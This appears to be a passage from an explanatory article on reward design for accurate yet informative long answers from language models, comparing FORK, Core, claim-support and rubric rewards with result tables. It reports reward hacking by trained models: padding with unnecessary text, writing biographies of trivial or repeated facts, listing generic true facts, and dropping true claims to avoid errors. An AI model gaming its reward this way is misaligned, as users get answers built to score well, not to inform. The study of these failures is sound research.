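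Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, of which 8 are necessary and correct, and covers half of the rubric. Its precision is 0.40 and its reward is 0.44. A second answer has 40 sentences, of which 10 are necessary and correct, and covers 60% of the rubric. It would get the higher reward if only coverage counted, but its precision is only 0.25, so its reward is 0.35.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the medical prompts with several rewards. The table gives results on new prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4, which didn't have the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

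| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (characters) | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with "necessary" and "factually correct" added to the rubric | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage, and its answers were less than half as long as those of the model trained on coverage. With β set to 1.25, coverage was 35.8% and precision was 49.0%. On HealthBench, which the training hadn't used, GPT-5.4 preferred the FORK model's answers 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the model trained on coverage.

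The third row shows that telling the grader accuracy matters isn't enough. An answer with one false sentence and an answer with ten both fail the criterion "factually correct", so errors after the first don't lower the score. The model can also recover the lost points by meeting other criteria. Under FORK, each false sentence lowers the reward.

FORK's precision counts a true but unnecessary sentence as a failure, so the gain in precision doesn't mean that twice as many claims were true. On a separate 7-point scale for factual correctness, the FORK model scored 0.76 points higher than models trained on coverage and about the same as the original model. FORK therefore seems to have prevented the loss of accuracy without making the model more accurate than before.

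### When accuracy is the only goal

Rewarding accuracy alone causes the opposite problem, because a model can avoid errors by saying little or stating the obvious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *CORE*, using FActScore's measure of factual precision. They fine-tuned models to write biographies made of trivial or repeated facts. One biography describes the footballer Adil Rami as a professional player who belongs to a squad and plays in a league.

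Their remedy, Core, is a filter that decides which claims should count before anyone checks them. It starts with a list of "bleached" claims, which are true of nearly everyone in the category, such as "is a person", "breathes" and "exists". It then gives each claim s in the biography a weight of roughly

−log P(s | bleached claims)

A claim that follows from the bleached claims has a probability near 1, so its weight is near zero. Claims that fit fewer people get more weight, as in Goren and colleagues' measure of information.

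The program selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, so ten paraphrases of the same fact count only once. It can keep only one of "was the command module pilot for Apollo 11" and "was a pilot", and the first has more weight.

| Biographies | Factual precision | Factual precision with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
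| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scores 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, but its score falls to almost zero once the filter is applied. Jiang and colleagues tested Core as a measure of answers but didn't train a model to maximize it. A model trained that way might still learn to give one safe but distinctive fact about each person, because Core doesn't penalize omissions.

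Training on accuracy alone can shorten answers even if nobody sets out to exploit the score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer a main reward of 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. This reward strongly favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 5 claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time.

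Both of the models they trained became more accurate and made fewer claims. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct shows what kind of claim disappeared. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| | True claims per answer, before → after | False claims per answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies from memory | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Other long answers from memory | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
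| Answers about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

In the biographies, the model's answers had been mostly invented, so shortening them did little harm. It dropped about ten false claims per answer and gained a few true ones, though in a second version of the training, which ignored the model's written reasoning, true claims fell to 2.7. In the other two rows, the model had been mostly right, and most of the claims it dropped were true. A brief answer from this model about a supplied document is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the information.

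Wang and colleagues tried to restore the lost detail by adding a bonus based on the number of claims in an answer relative to the original model's answer. The answers grew longer again, but this version was the least accurate of those they compared on all three sets of questions, probably because the bonus counted false claims as well as true ones. The main reward also drops to zero once an answer contains one false claim, so adding more false claims doesn't reduce it further but still increases the bonus.

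The researchers also tested whether the model's new habit of admitting ignorance carried over to other prompts. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, then tested it on prompts without the instruction. The model stopped declining unanswerable questions altogether.

### Paying only for details that check out

Chen and colleagues count a claim toward the detail bonus only if web searches support it. This resembles the reward for matching names in the experiment on descriptions of activations, but it checks whole claims. If an answer has T claims and F of them are supported, its reward is

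F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term is nearly the same as factual precision. The second rewards supported detail, with each additional claim worth less than the one before. In the third, B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

Suppose an answer has 40 claims and 30 are supported. With the first term alone, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if it has at least a 73% chance of being supported. A detail bonus with λ = 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 65%. If the checker is reliable, the bonus therefore encourages the model to take slightly more risk, but not to add claims that are probably false.

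The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
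| Precision, preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail bonus to precision raised both the number of supported claims and their share of all claims, so a model can be rewarded for detail without learning to invent it.

Rewarding precision alone also increased detail, although Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for accuracy tends to shorten answers. The "+ 1" in the first term may explain the increase. The researchers included it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that an answer with one true claim scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98. In an earlier stage of training without this term, they fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers to each question, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

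The answers in the third row have the highest precision but were the least popular. The researchers found that the model had padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Each fact may be precise, but the list would fit any other immigration attorney just as well, so the reward had produced text that was detailed and true but still generic.

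The preference term mostly solved this problem. Chen and colleagues chose the version that rewards precision and preference as their main model, so its reward has no explicit bonus for detail. When they gave the detail bonus ten times more weight, unsupported claims rose from 12.8 to 17.0 per answer and the padding returned.

### Combining support with a checklist

A count of supported claims can't distinguish an important fact from a trivial one, but a rubric can. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, a later paper by several of the researchers behind the claim-count experiment, combined the two approaches. In their reward, half of the points depend on whether every sentence is supported, 40% on coverage of a rubric written for the question, and 10% on whether a language model prefers the answer to the original model's. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

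| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, rubric, preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The rubric alone more than doubled the number of claims and cut the share of fully supported answers by more than half. Some of that drop comes from length, since an answer with more claims is less likely to be fully supported. Wang and colleagues report that the share of individual claims that were supported changed much less during training than the other measures.

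The same reasoning makes the last row more impressive, because the model made 50% more claims than the original and a larger share of its answers were still fully supported. A second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, also improved on both measures. Support rose from 20.6% to 38.2%, and coverage rose from 36.4% to 46.1%.

The third row shows training with a reward like the one from Chen and colleagues, but with an all-or-nothing test in place of precision. The trained model made more claims than the original model but covered less of the rubric, so the added claims were evidently not the ones the questions called for.

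When the models had to write biographies from memory, nearly every answer still contained at least one unsupported sentence, whichever reward was used. The researchers attribute this to the models' lack of knowledge about the people. Confabulation is most likely when a model lacks knowledge, and none of these rewards got the models to leave out everything they didn't know.

### Rewards that avoided both failures

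Three of these designs made answers more informative than the original model's without making them less accurate: Chen and colleagues' reward with precision and preference, FORK, and the combination of support, rubric and preference. All three penalize both false statements and the omission of useful information. The coverage reward barely penalized false statements, and the all-claims-correct reward penalized omissions only slightly.

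The sizes of the penalties for errors and omissions also matter. The rubric with "factually correct" added to it penalized both, but the penalty for errors was too small. As the incentive formula predicts, the model wrote almost as much padding as before.

All three designs rely on automated checking, and language models also did the final scoring. If the graders in training and testing miss the same kinds of false detail, the results will look better than they are. Most of the evidence comes from small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

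A reward can also make a model more accurate without making it vaguer on the subjects it knows least about. Only Kang and colleagues examined whether this happened. In a second set of experiments, they used reinforcement learning that added 2 points for each true claim and deducted 3 for each false one, so including a claim raised the expected reward only if it was more than 60% likely to be true.

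Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so a second model, called a reward model, estimated the points. A reward model trained on another system's answers gave high scores to claims it couldn't assess, which rewarded false details again. Kang and colleagues instead trained the reward model on scored answers from the model they were going to improve. Answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong in that data, so the reward model learned to give such answers low scores.

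Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training with this more cautious reward model raised the share of true facts from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. The language model gave at least as many true facts and far fewer false ones. In the paper's examples, it was also less specific about less familiar titles. It described *Sam and Friends* only as a series of short films with puppets, which gets the format wrong but doesn't include an invented dog or a boy named Jimmy.
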